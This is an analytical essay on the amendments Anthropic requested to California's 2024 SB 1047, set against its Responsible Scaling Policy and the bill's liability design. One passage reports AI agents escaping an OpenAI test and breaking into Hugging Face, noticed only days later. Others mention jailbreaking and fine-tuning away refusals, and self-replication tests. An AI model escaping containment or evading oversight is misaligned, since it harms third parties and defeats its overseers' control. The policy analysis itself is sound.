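# Anthropic's Requested Amendments to California's SB 1047 in 2024

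## What would SB 1047 have required when Anthropic wrote its first letter?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to guard against catastrophes that their models might cause or help someone cause. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

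Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, was one of the few firms likely to train a model large enough to fall under the bill. In the first of its two letters about the bill, dated July 23 and addressed to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic offered to support it if a long list of amendments were made. In the second, sent to Newsom on August 21 after the bill had been heavily revised, the company wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

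The first letter concerned the July 3, 2024 version of the bill (the July text), which LegiScan reproduces under the bill's formal title, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). LegiScan lists no newer version until August 19.

### Covered models and critical harms

A company had duties as a developer under the bill only if it trained a "covered model". Until 2027, it could do that in two ways. The first was to train a new model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A new model had to meet both thresholds, so falling computing prices alone could not bring a small company under the bill. The second was to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an existing covered model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) by training it on more data. Fine-tuning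 had no cost threshold.

The bill counted unmodified copies of a covered model, smaller fine-tunes, and copies combined with other software as "covered model derivatives". The original developer's safeguards had to extend to these derivatives even when someone else had made them. Much of the industry's alarm about liability for other people's misuse came from this requirement.

From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division (FMD), could reset the two operation counts by regulation. It could not change the $100 million floor, which would rise only with inflation. The staff analysis in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) stressed that only new legislation could alter it.

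No model was known to qualify at the time. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), summarizing the July text for its clients, put the largest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations. That was half the threshold, which the firm expected developers to cross within a year.

The catastrophes that the bill was meant to prevent went by the name "critical harm". A covered model or a derivative had to cause or enable the harm, by one of four routes:

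1. someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
2. cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, for which the model provides precise instructions, result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
3. a model acting with limited human oversight does harm on the same scale, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
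4. some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

The July text did not specify a number for "mass casualties". It excluded harms that came from information available from sources other than a covered model, and harms done by larger software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's dangerous abilities. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on June 18 that nobody had objected to her directly about the weapons clause or the $500 million figure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The open-ended fourth route was more contentious, and Anthropic would ask for its removal.

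### A developer's duties, in order

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. These cybersecurity protections had to be appropriate to the risk, including the risk from highly skilled and well-resourced attackers. The developer also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under its own control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The privacy committee's staff emphasized this because open-source developers feared that the bill would require a kill switch in every model.

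The third and largest of the pre-training duties was to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risk over the life of the model. Under the July text, complying with the plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The plan had to name specific tests for the model and its derivatives, and the results that would be enough to give that assurance. An outsider had to be able to replicate the testing and check whether the developer had followed the plan. The plan also had to state when the developer would shut the model down and how the developer could amend the plan. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance, and the developer had to send the FMD a copy of the plan and any revised version within ten business days of the revision.

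Several companies already had a similar document, called a scaling policy. This is a voluntary commitment to test each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and to adopt stronger safety and security measures once a model crosses a stated threshold. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own policies, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) described SSPs as "broadly similar in spirit" to these policies. But a company can rewrite its own scaling policy if it works badly, whereas an SSP had to meet a standard set in law, and this difference mattered a great deal to Anthropic.

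A second group of duties applied before the developer used or released the model. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not put the model to commercial or public use. Foley & Lardner noted that this prohibition did not mention private use, so its effect on models that a company kept in-house was unclear.

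Each year after that, the developer had to review its SSP and reevaluate its safeguards. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior also had to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury and send it to the FMD. The certificate had to cover, among other things, the risk that the SSP might be insufficient even if everyone followed it. From 2028, an outside auditor would check compliance each year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the FMD within 72 hours of learning of them.

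The best figure on the record for the cost of complying comes from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and that took no position on the bill. Painter told the June 18 hearing that such testing took weeks, at least for the models of the day, and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. A few million dollars is a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The estimate left out audits, certificates and lawyers, and it could not account for the risk of a lawsuit, which Wiener took to be the industry's real objection.

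### Clouds, prices and whistleblowers

The bill would also have applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, even if they trained no models themselves. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's models.

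Another section would have required operators of computing clusters, and developers selling access to covered models, to publish uniform price schedules. Wiener argued that this would help startups looking for computing power. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funded it.

The whistleblower section barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the state. It also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on dangerous capabilities. It applied even to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

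### Who would enforce it, and by what standard

The Attorney General could sue over a breach of any part of the bill, and the Labor Commissioner could sue over breaches of the whistleblower section that also violated the state's Labor Code. The bill gave the public no new right to sue, though an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for temporary relief. The FMD would sit in the existing Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The FMD would issue guidance and receive developers' reports. Developers would have to "consider" its guidance, along with that of federal and other standard-setters. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to adopt it.

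All this would have applied in addition to the ordinary law of negligence. As summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". This standard is usually called reasonable care, meaning what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. Someone who took reasonable care and caused an accident anyway is not negligent, but would still have to pay under strict liability. Wiener told the June hearing that he had turned down requests to write strict liability into the bill.

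The standard for an SSP was reasonable assurance, which the July text defined only as not meaning full or practical certainty. Reasonable care is a test of conduct, whereas reasonable assurance, on the most natural reading, is a test of what the plan can show. A developer might run every test that its careful competitors ran and still be unable to tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. It would have a decent argument that it took reasonable care, but it is much more doubtful that its SSP would provide reasonable assurance. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that reasonable assurance was probably the more demanding standard and certainly the less settled one, since reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it.

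The July text allowed injunctions, civil penalties and damages. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and here it could go as far as shutting down or deleting a model. A civil penalty is a fine paid to the state, and damages compensate for loss. A court could grant an injunction only if the model had already done some harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, but fines had no such condition. From 2026, the state could therefore have fined a developer for an inadequate SSP even if nothing had gone wrong. This is the core of what Anthropic called "pre-harm enforcement".

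Wiener had described the bill differently at the June hearing, saying that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. Neither the June nor the July text limited fines in that way, so Anthropic's reading was the accurate one on this point.

### From introduction to the Appropriations Committee

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7. Under the March version, a developer first had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed this exemption, leaving a single list of requirements for every covered model. Ronak Daylami, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, acknowledged that the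 new structure was more straightforward but opposed the bill as strongly as before.

LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0 on June 18, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on July 2. The next day, the Assembly amended the bill and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, which considers what a bill will cost the state. A hearing was scheduled for August 7.

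In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth movement. Most of the opposition came from business associations, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, described the requirements as confusing and infeasible and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. An industry coalition made the same argument about federal action in a letter of May 8, posted by the software trade association SIIA (2024). Wiener replied in June that he too would prefer a uniform federal law, but that Congress had passed almost nothing significant on technology since the 1990s. Testifying that month, Daylami focused more on the bill's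 substance, arguing that its thresholds were arbitrary, that it would make developers liable for what others do downstream, and that no developer could meet the duties it imposed before training.

Anthropic sided with neither the supporters nor the opponents, and headed its letter "support if amended", a recognized but slightly odd position in Sacramento. An organization uses it to tell a bill's author which changes would win its support, but the official tally may not count it. In California State Senate's *Position Letters* (2020), the Senate's housing committee treated such letters as taking no position, but listed "oppose unless amended" as opposition. Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) has the same rule. Anthropic was writing to an Assembly committee, whose practice may have differed.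 The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had taken the same stance at the June hearing, during the roll call of opponents, and Bauer-Kahan said it threw her off.

In the letter, Anthropic committed to supporting SB 1047 if the legislature made every change on the company's list. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill.

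## What did Anthropic ask for, and how much of it came from its own scaling policy?

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the July letter to Buffy Wicks, the Oakland Democrat who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the letter's central proposal as shifting from enforcement before harm occurs to holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes. Anthropic did not support SB 1047 "in its current form", but it thought the bill's aims were worthy and most of its drawbacks could be removed.

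Anthropic objected to how SB 1047 would regulate the industry, not to state regulation itself. It wrote that existing models were in most cases incapable of catastrophic harm, that models in the near future probably would be capable of it, and that private companies had too little incentive to manage the danger well.

### What Anthropic wanted to keep, and what it wanted gone

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier companies should have a plan resembling an SSP, be open and honest with the public about how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. It blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions outside this core and hoped that cutting them would broaden support.

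Anthropic objected to three kinds of provision, beginning with broad pre-harm enforcement. It thought this might suit a mature industry, but AI safety researchers were still working out best practices. It saw a substantial risk that the legislature and state agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

Anthropic also criticized the Frontier Model Division (FMD) and the new powers of the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. It called their mandate broad and vague, and pointed out that these agencies had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. It repeated a worry it attributed to other stakeholders, that an FMD with a political agenda might harm startups and independent developers. Anthropic also thought that the rules on pricing, parts of the labor section, and the customer checks for cloud providers did little to address catastrophic risk.

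Anthropic wanted to delete the provisions that did little about catastrophic risk. In place of pre-harm enforcement and the new agency, it proposed what it called deterrence, a framework in three parts:

1. A company developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish an SSP, but the state neither prescribes nor enforces what is in it.
2. Before any harm, the state only makes sure that companies publish their SSPs and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
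3. If a catastrophe occurs, and a company's SSP fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed, the company shares the liability, even if someone downstream partly caused the harm.

Anthropic called shared liability the core of the proposal. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court will blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way of preventing it. But an AI developer can in principle train its system not to help, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

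Anthropic listed the approach's appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" as one of its advantages. Skeptics could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is an odd advantage to claim, because Anthropic also called private incentives inadequate in the same letter. The two statements are consistent only if the prospect of liability would change a skeptic's behavior before the catastrophe.

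### The fifteen requests

Anthropic turned the framework into six main amendments:

1. Limit pre-harm enforcement to failures to develop, publish or implement an SSP, materially false statements about one, and imminent catastrophic risks to public safety.
2. Make the quality of the SSP a factor in deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer exercised reasonable care.
3. Eliminate the FMD, and let the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) raise the threshold for covered models.
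4. Delete the section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models.
5. Delete the section on customer checks for large purchases of cloud computing.
6. Narrow whistleblower protection to reports of false statements about an SSP or noncompliance with it.

It then listed nine changes that it called minor:

7. Expect less precision and less reproducibility from the test procedures in an SSP.
8. Fix a possible catch-22 that would bar outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it.
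9. Remove mentions of criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury".
10. Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all fourth route.
11. Have developers publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the FMD.
12. Remove the whistleblower requirements that refer to contractors and subcontractors.
13. Count a fine-tune as a new model once it costs $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater.
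14. Replace deletion of a model's weights, as a remedy, with "full securing": delete all but a few copies and store those under high security.
15. Extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

"Minor" is generous for some of these. Dropping the catch-all would have changed which catastrophes the law covered, and the new reporting deadline was five times as long as the old one. Anthropic also introduced the nine with the words "such as", which left the list slightly open. That is awkward in a letter that promised support only if the legislature made all of the proposed amendments. (In August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the legislature had adopted many of them and left out many others.)

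The list of requests does not quite match the framework. Under the framework, the state acts before harm only to enforce publication and honesty. The first request would also let it act when a company fails to implement its SSP, a much stronger power because it makes the company's own promises legally binding. Anthropic also wrote that deterrence would remove the need for rulemaking, yet it wanted GovOps to make rules about the threshold after public notice and comment. Those rules could only have narrowed the law's coverage, whereas the July text would have let the FMD reset the operation counts.

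Anthropic's request about fine-tuning is less of a concession to industry than it looks. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so that the July text's two thresholds coincide, then a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $30 million. For a model of that size, Anthropic's $10 million threshold would have covered smaller fine-tunes than the July text did. For a model that cost $1 billion, the threshold would have risen to $100 million. Anthropic said it wanted a predictable threshold that only larger, better-resourced companies would reach.

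### The policy Anthropic already had

The first version of the RSP, effective September 19, 2023, was in force throughout the debate. Anthropic (2023) built it around "AI safety levels" (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a set of capabilities with the safeguards required for models that have them.

A chess program, or a language model from 2018, is at ASL-1 and needs no safeguards. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed Claude 2, covers models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs that it can replicate itself without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but committed to doing so before it trained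 any ASL-3 model.

The safeguards for ASL-3 came in two groups. Containment measures applied even if Anthropic only possessed the model, and required the company to make it unlikely that hackers or terrorists could steal the weights, and expensive even for states to do so. Deployment measures covered any use of the model, including inside the company. The main one was red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous output from a system. World-class specialists had to try this at length without succeeding.

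Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months regardless, to learn when it was approaching the next level. Effective compute is roughly the computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin below the point of real concern, so that training would not pass that point between tests.

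After a test was triggered, training could continue if the containment measures for the next level were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until those measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior figures, including the chief executive and the head of security, would consider deleting them.

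Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. The commitment was serious as written, but Anthropic judged its own compliance. The company ran the tests, decided whether they had been too cautious, and could change the policy with its board's approval after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. The RSP also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

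Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), estimated in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that he had spent 10–20% of his time for three months working on the RSP, while another co-founder spent half of theirs. Even so, Anthropic told Wicks that applying the RSP to a product launch for the first time "uncovered many ambiguities". By July 2024, Anthropic had applied the policy to two major launches and judged it both effective and a reasonable burden for a company able to train a covered model.

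Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published two months before the letter, gives a fuller account. Experts disagreed about which threats to prioritize, even in established fields such as biological weapons. No test could guarantee that it had revealed everything a model could do, and there was no clear line between trying very hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. After the tests of Claude 3 Opus, an internal team assigned to criticize the process said the testers might not have elicited the model's full abilities. About 8% of the company's employees were working on security or related areas. Anthropic concluded that "overly-specific requirements" were unlikely to last where research questions remained open.

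Over the same period, the company repeatedly described such policies as a step toward regulation. At the summit in November 2023, Amodei called them a prototype for regulation but not a substitute for it. He wanted governments to take the best elements of several companies' policies and build "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight", rather than copy Anthropic's text into law. In the May reflections, Anthropic hoped that, as commercial pressures grew, the industry would move from voluntary commitments to established best practices and then to regulation.

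### Which requests came from the policy?

Four of the fifteen requests follow the logic of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic wrote and published the RSP, revised it by its own procedure, and answered to no outside standard-setter. Its requests would have put every developer's safety plan in much the same position by narrowing enforcement before harm occurs, eliminating the Frontier Model Division, and having developers publish their safety and security protocols instead of filing them.

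The narrower whistleblower section also resembles the RSP. Anthropic had promised in the RSP to give its staff an anonymous way to report noncompliance, and in May 2024 it announced that it had done so. Both the RSP and the proposed amendment cover reports that the company has departed from its plan. The July text would also have protected an employee who thought a model was dangerous even though the company was following its plan. Anthropic's amendment would have left that employee to rely on existing labor law. Unlike the bill, which directed reports to the state, the RSP directed them to an Anthropic officer.

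Three more requests plausibly came from experience of testing and running models. The clearest case is the request for looser test plans. Anthropic compared policies like SSPs to "wet clay" and warned that the bill might lock the industry into poor practices. It added that developers could not practically describe every pre-release test completely and reproducibly before starting a training run that might last months.

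The RSP partly supports this, because Anthropic had published tests of roughly the kind the July text required for self-replication, but not for biological weapons. For self-replication, it described five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, and gave the instructions for the model, a budget of about $1,000 per attempt and criteria for success. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the warning threshold if it passed half of the tasks. An outsider could have replicated much of this, but Anthropic called the tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change. Biological weapons were the first area of misuse Anthropic was working on, but it published no tests for them because it was still working out with experts what to measure.

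Anthropic defended its request for a 15-day reporting deadline by citing its experience deploying models. It argued, without giving an example, that a 72-hour deadline would distract people who were trying to deal with an incident. The RSP sets a stricter standard for repairs. Under it, Anthropic aimed to promptly fix any newly discovered flaw that enabled catastrophic harm, for example within half the time in which such harm could realistically occur. The catch-22 about outside testing is a drafting problem that any careful reader might have found, though it would have mattered especially to Anthropic, which had already worked with outsiders to test its models.

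The other eight requests have little or no basis in the RSP. They include the central request, which would have made the quality of an SSP count in deciding liability. Anthropic took this idea from negligence law, and it described the amended bill as mostly a way of strengthening and clarifying existing tort law, under which people sue over injuries. The RSP is a plan for preventing a catastrophe and does not address who is liable after one. It therefore explains Anthropic's proposed deletions from the bill much better than its proposed additions.

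Uniform pricing had nothing to do with scaling policies. Anthropic called it unrelated to preventing catastrophes and said it might have unintended effects on the market. It objected that customer checks duplicated federal requirements, which it did not name, and were outside the scope of developer safety. It did not oppose such checks in principle, and in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) it had suggested putting certain dangerous model capabilities behind "know your customer" rules. It justified the military exclusion by arguing that defense policy is a matter for the federal government. Its request to remove perjury was also based on a legal argument, and its request on the fine-tuning threshold concerned who should be burdened.

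Some of the eight requested amendments conflict with the RSP. The clearest example is the removal of the catch-all. In the policy, Anthropic had defined catastrophic risk by scale, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. It named two general sources of such risk, misuse and autonomy, and expected to revise that list as its understanding improved. A legislature following the RSP would have kept a catch-all, perhaps with a much higher dollar figure than the bill's $500 million. But vague wording can be much riskier for a company in a statute than in a document the company interprets itself.

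Anthropic objected that the July text seemed to cover contractors of every kind, from data labelers to food vendors, potentially hundreds of thousands of people. The objection to the wording was fair, but Anthropic's own RSP extended safety rules beyond employees to the partners that distribute the company's models, and its security appendix called for regular reviews of suppliers. A contractor who works directly with a dangerous model may be as well placed as an employee to notice a problem.

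"Full securing" resembles the lockdown that the RSP prescribed for a model that had unexpectedly crossed a threshold. But the RSP also let Anthropic delete the model if the danger merited it, while Anthropic's amendment would have prevented a court from ordering deletion. Anthropic's reason was that deletion irreversibly destroys an asset that took enormous time and resources to create, which is equally true when the company's own executives order it.

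### Does a year of revision argue against state standards?

Much of the letter's case is an inference from Anthropic's own difficulties with its RSP. The company's leaders had worked on the policy for months and still left parts of it unclear, and state officials have less experience with frontier models than they do. A state standard written in 2024 would therefore probably contain mistakes, which are hard to undo once they are in law. Anthropic had made this last point in March, when it wrote that regulations tend to accumulate and that it would therefore advocate a "minimal viable policy".

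All of that is plausible, but it supports only keeping particular tests and safeguards out of a statute, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. The July text mostly did this already. It required reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk and let each developer choose its own tests and write its own plan. A developer that learned something new could revise the plan and send the FMD a copy. The demand for replicable test procedures was rigid, and Anthropic had good grounds for asking the legislature to relax it, but the legislature could have done that and kept the reasonable assurance standard.

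Anthropic had recommended much the same division for itself. In its May reflections, the company wrote that safeguards were often hard to specify in advance, and proposed binding itself to a goal instead. For security, the goal might be defense against non-state attackers. Anthropic would leave the detailed controls open, but before relying on them it would have disinterested experts review them and seek the board's approval.

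Anthropic could reply that a company can correct its own misjudgment about whether it has met its goal without going to court, but if an Attorney General misjudges this, the company faces a lawsuit and large penalties under a standard with little precedent. A sensible developer might then write its plan to satisfy lawyers and stop experimenting. Anthropic's letter makes only part of this argument, which is probably the best one for its position. But the argument concerns penalties and the vagueness of "reasonable assurance". It does not show that the state should wait for a catastrophe before judging whether a plan is adequate.

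Freedom to revise also has a drawback, which Anthropic had itself identified. In May, it explained that it specified in advance which test results would signal an intolerable risk, and that clear commitments like these helped keep production pressures from loosening its standards. It accepted that the thresholds might be crude or arbitrary as a result. In July, Anthropic wrote only about the benefits of iteration and did not mention that a company free to revise its plan as the science changes could also revise it because a launch is approaching.

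Anthropic's earlier policy positions had been more demanding. In June 2023, in comments to the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Anthropic (2023) asked the government to mandate external red-teaming before developers released advanced systems. In March 2024, Anthropic called testing under policies like its RSP "insufficient" because it relied on the decisions of individual private companies. It expected the law to eventually require third-party testing of widely deployed models, after practice runs to find out which tests worked. Its fifteen requests on SB 1047 did not include any such testing requirement, but they would not have removed the yearly outside audits due from 2028.

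The most charitable reading is that Anthropic thought binding standards were a good idea but premature. Its later positions fit this reading. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency", and Quartz (2026) reported that the company now wanted mandatory testing, at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer, and civil penalties tied to global revenue. The change from 2023 to 2024 is harder to explain this way. Perhaps Anthropic saw a difference between a required procedure, which a technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology might run, and a state lawyer's judgment that a plan was not good enough. But mandatory red-teaming before release is still a requirement that applies before any harm occurs, and in July 2024 Anthropic wanted very few of those.

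### Thresholds and a pause

Anthropic's version of the bill would not have required capability thresholds or a commitment to pause, the most distinctive parts of the RSP. Each company would have decided what went into its own SSP, so a developer could have published a plan that didn't specify when it would tighten safeguards or stop. If it followed that plan, it would have faced little risk of state action until something went wrong.

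The July text had no graduated thresholds either, but it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, which came close to a pause. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the bill did not define "unreasonable risk". Anthropic did not ask the state to drop this ban. Its first request would only have prevented the state from enforcing the ban in advance, unless the danger was imminent and catastrophic.

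The word "implement" in that request does have the opposite effect, because a company that wrote a pause into its SSP would have had to honor it. If Anthropic had used its RSP as its SSP, a voluntary promise would have become enforceable. But the same rule would have given a competitor still deciding what to promise a reason to promise less, and the only deterrent would have been the fear of having a thin plan criticized in court after a catastrophe.

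Anthropic rewrote its voluntary promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the rewrite, prefers this candor to commitments the company would not keep in practice, but warns that other developers may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

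### Commercial interest

A simpler explanation of the requests is that they would have saved Anthropic money and trouble. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argued that AI industry leaders say they want regulation until someone tries to regulate them. Lovely was criticizing the industry as a whole, and described Anthropic as the closest thing the bill had to an industry supporter. A harsher critic of the company, in the LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, accused it of warning against overregulation when it should have been pressing for strong policies, and noted that it had recently joined TechNet, one of the trade groups opposing SB 1047.

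The California State Assembly's staff analysis of the bill gave lawmakers a version of the argument before Anthropic wrote its letter. It quoted a June 2024 open letter by current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of financial incentives to avoid oversight and doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", a category that includes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could change this.

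Anthropic said it wanted a leaner bill because it would attract wider support while still being a large advance in safety. The requests are consistent with that motive but also with self-interest, because most of them would have reduced what a developer had to do or what it risked. The main exceptions are the duty to publish a safety and security protocol and the clause that would have let a court count a poor protocol against the developer that wrote it.

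Anthropic's proposal would have let a skeptical rival publish a thin plan and accept the legal risk, which is hard to explain as an attempt to gain a commercial advantage. Anthropic was already devoting executives' time, testing and security staff to its RSP, so a law that held rivals to a similar standard would have burdened them more than Anthropic. The proposal makes more sense if Anthropic was worried about unpredictable penalties, as its rivals were.

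Either explanation fits most of the fifteen requests. A company that sincerely thought the science too young for state standards would want to narrow pre-harm enforcement and drop the FMD, and so would a company that disliked being sued. The explanations make different predictions where a request departs from the RSP, as with the catch-all, the contractors and the deletion of weights. In the RSP, which it applies itself, Anthropic had accepted an open-ended definition of catastrophe, duties reaching beyond its own staff, and the possible destruction of a model, but it objected to all three when the state would be applying the rules.

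## Can liability after a catastrophe replace enforcement before one?

Anthropic had a serious argument for deterrence, even if its proposal also served its own interests. Nobody yet knew the best way to stop a frontier model from causing a catastrophe, and the companies building these models knew the most about it. If the state enforced standards at that stage, it might well pick the wrong ones, and companies would spend their effort complying with them. A company that expected to pay for a catastrophe would instead look for measures that actually prevented one. Anthropic also thought it fair to make developers pay when someone else misused their models, because developers can train models to refuse harmful requests.

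The weakest step is the assumption that the company could pay for the damage. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and a large catastrophe could cost many times that. The other steps also have problems, but most objections to them have decent replies.

### Who knows what works?

Anthropic's trouble with its own RSP is good evidence that best practice was unsettled in 2024. This is also a problem for Anthropic's proposed liability clause, which would have measured a failed SSP against best practices or relevant standards. If nobody knows what best practice is, a court has nothing to compare the SSP with, and the developer can argue that its thin plan was as good as anyone's.

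Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented. Each SSP would be a public record of what a company considered reasonable care, so a court could compare the failed plan with those of competitors. This comparison would be useful if most companies published detailed plans. But if they all published plans with little detail, as the proposal allowed, the failed plan would look normal. American courts can still find a whole industry careless, but they would need another source for the higher standard.

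Developers know more than officials about how they train and test their models, but they may not know enough about what the models are doing. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. Anthropic could answer that the prospect of liability gives a company a reason to watch its agents more closely, but OpenAI found out late even though it was already subject to ordinary negligence law.

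How much to worry that regulators will choose the wrong practice depends on who would choose instead. In July 2024, a critic reviewing Anthropic's requests one by one asked who would judge the quality of an SSP after a catastrophe. The critic was not sure that a court would do better than the FMD. The critic thought industry was less likely to capture a court, but that a court would almost certainly have no AI experts.

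A court has some advantages. It can hear expert witnesses from both sides, it knows what went wrong, and a bad ruling against one company does less damage than a bad rule for all of them. But after thousands of deaths, omitting almost any test will look negligent. Companies that foresee this may write their plans to protect themselves in court, which is the same distortion that penalties before harm might cause.

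The difference between courts and regulators is also smaller than it looks, because under the July text the Attorney General had to sue, and a judge would still have made the final decision on whether a plan was adequate. The judge would have ruled before a catastrophe, and could have consulted agency guidance but not evidence from an actual disaster.

The same critic thought that removing pre-harm enforcement would take away both the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes and the state's main means of imposing unjustified costs. The critic was very unsure whether the Attorney General would have caught a grossly inadequate testing plan, which might have depended on who ran the FMD. The critic expected the bill to have much less effect, good or bad, if every amendment were made, and would have preferred, without much enthusiasm, to take the chance on the FMD.

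The critic was less sympathetic to Anthropic on testing, and argued that a company may not be able to carry out its own procedure reliably if it cannot write it down precisely enough for others to repeat. This argument has some merit, though a research team can often do skilled work that it would struggle to specify months ahead.

Another participant in the discussion argued that if extremely capable AI was only two or three years away, government had to start building its expertise immediately, because that would take about as long. Anthropic had itself told the legislature that catastrophic capabilities were likely in the near future, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that the state should wait for the field to mature. Its best reply is that a badly designed agency can be worse than a late one, but this is a stronger reason to give a new agency modest powers at the start than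 to have no agency.

### The laptop comparison

Anthropic distinguishes an AI developer from a laptop manufacturer because the developer can train its model to refuse. One objection is that such training is unreliable. Users find ways to talk models out of refusing, and anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away. A developer that has published the weights is therefore in a position much closer to the laptop manufacturer's.

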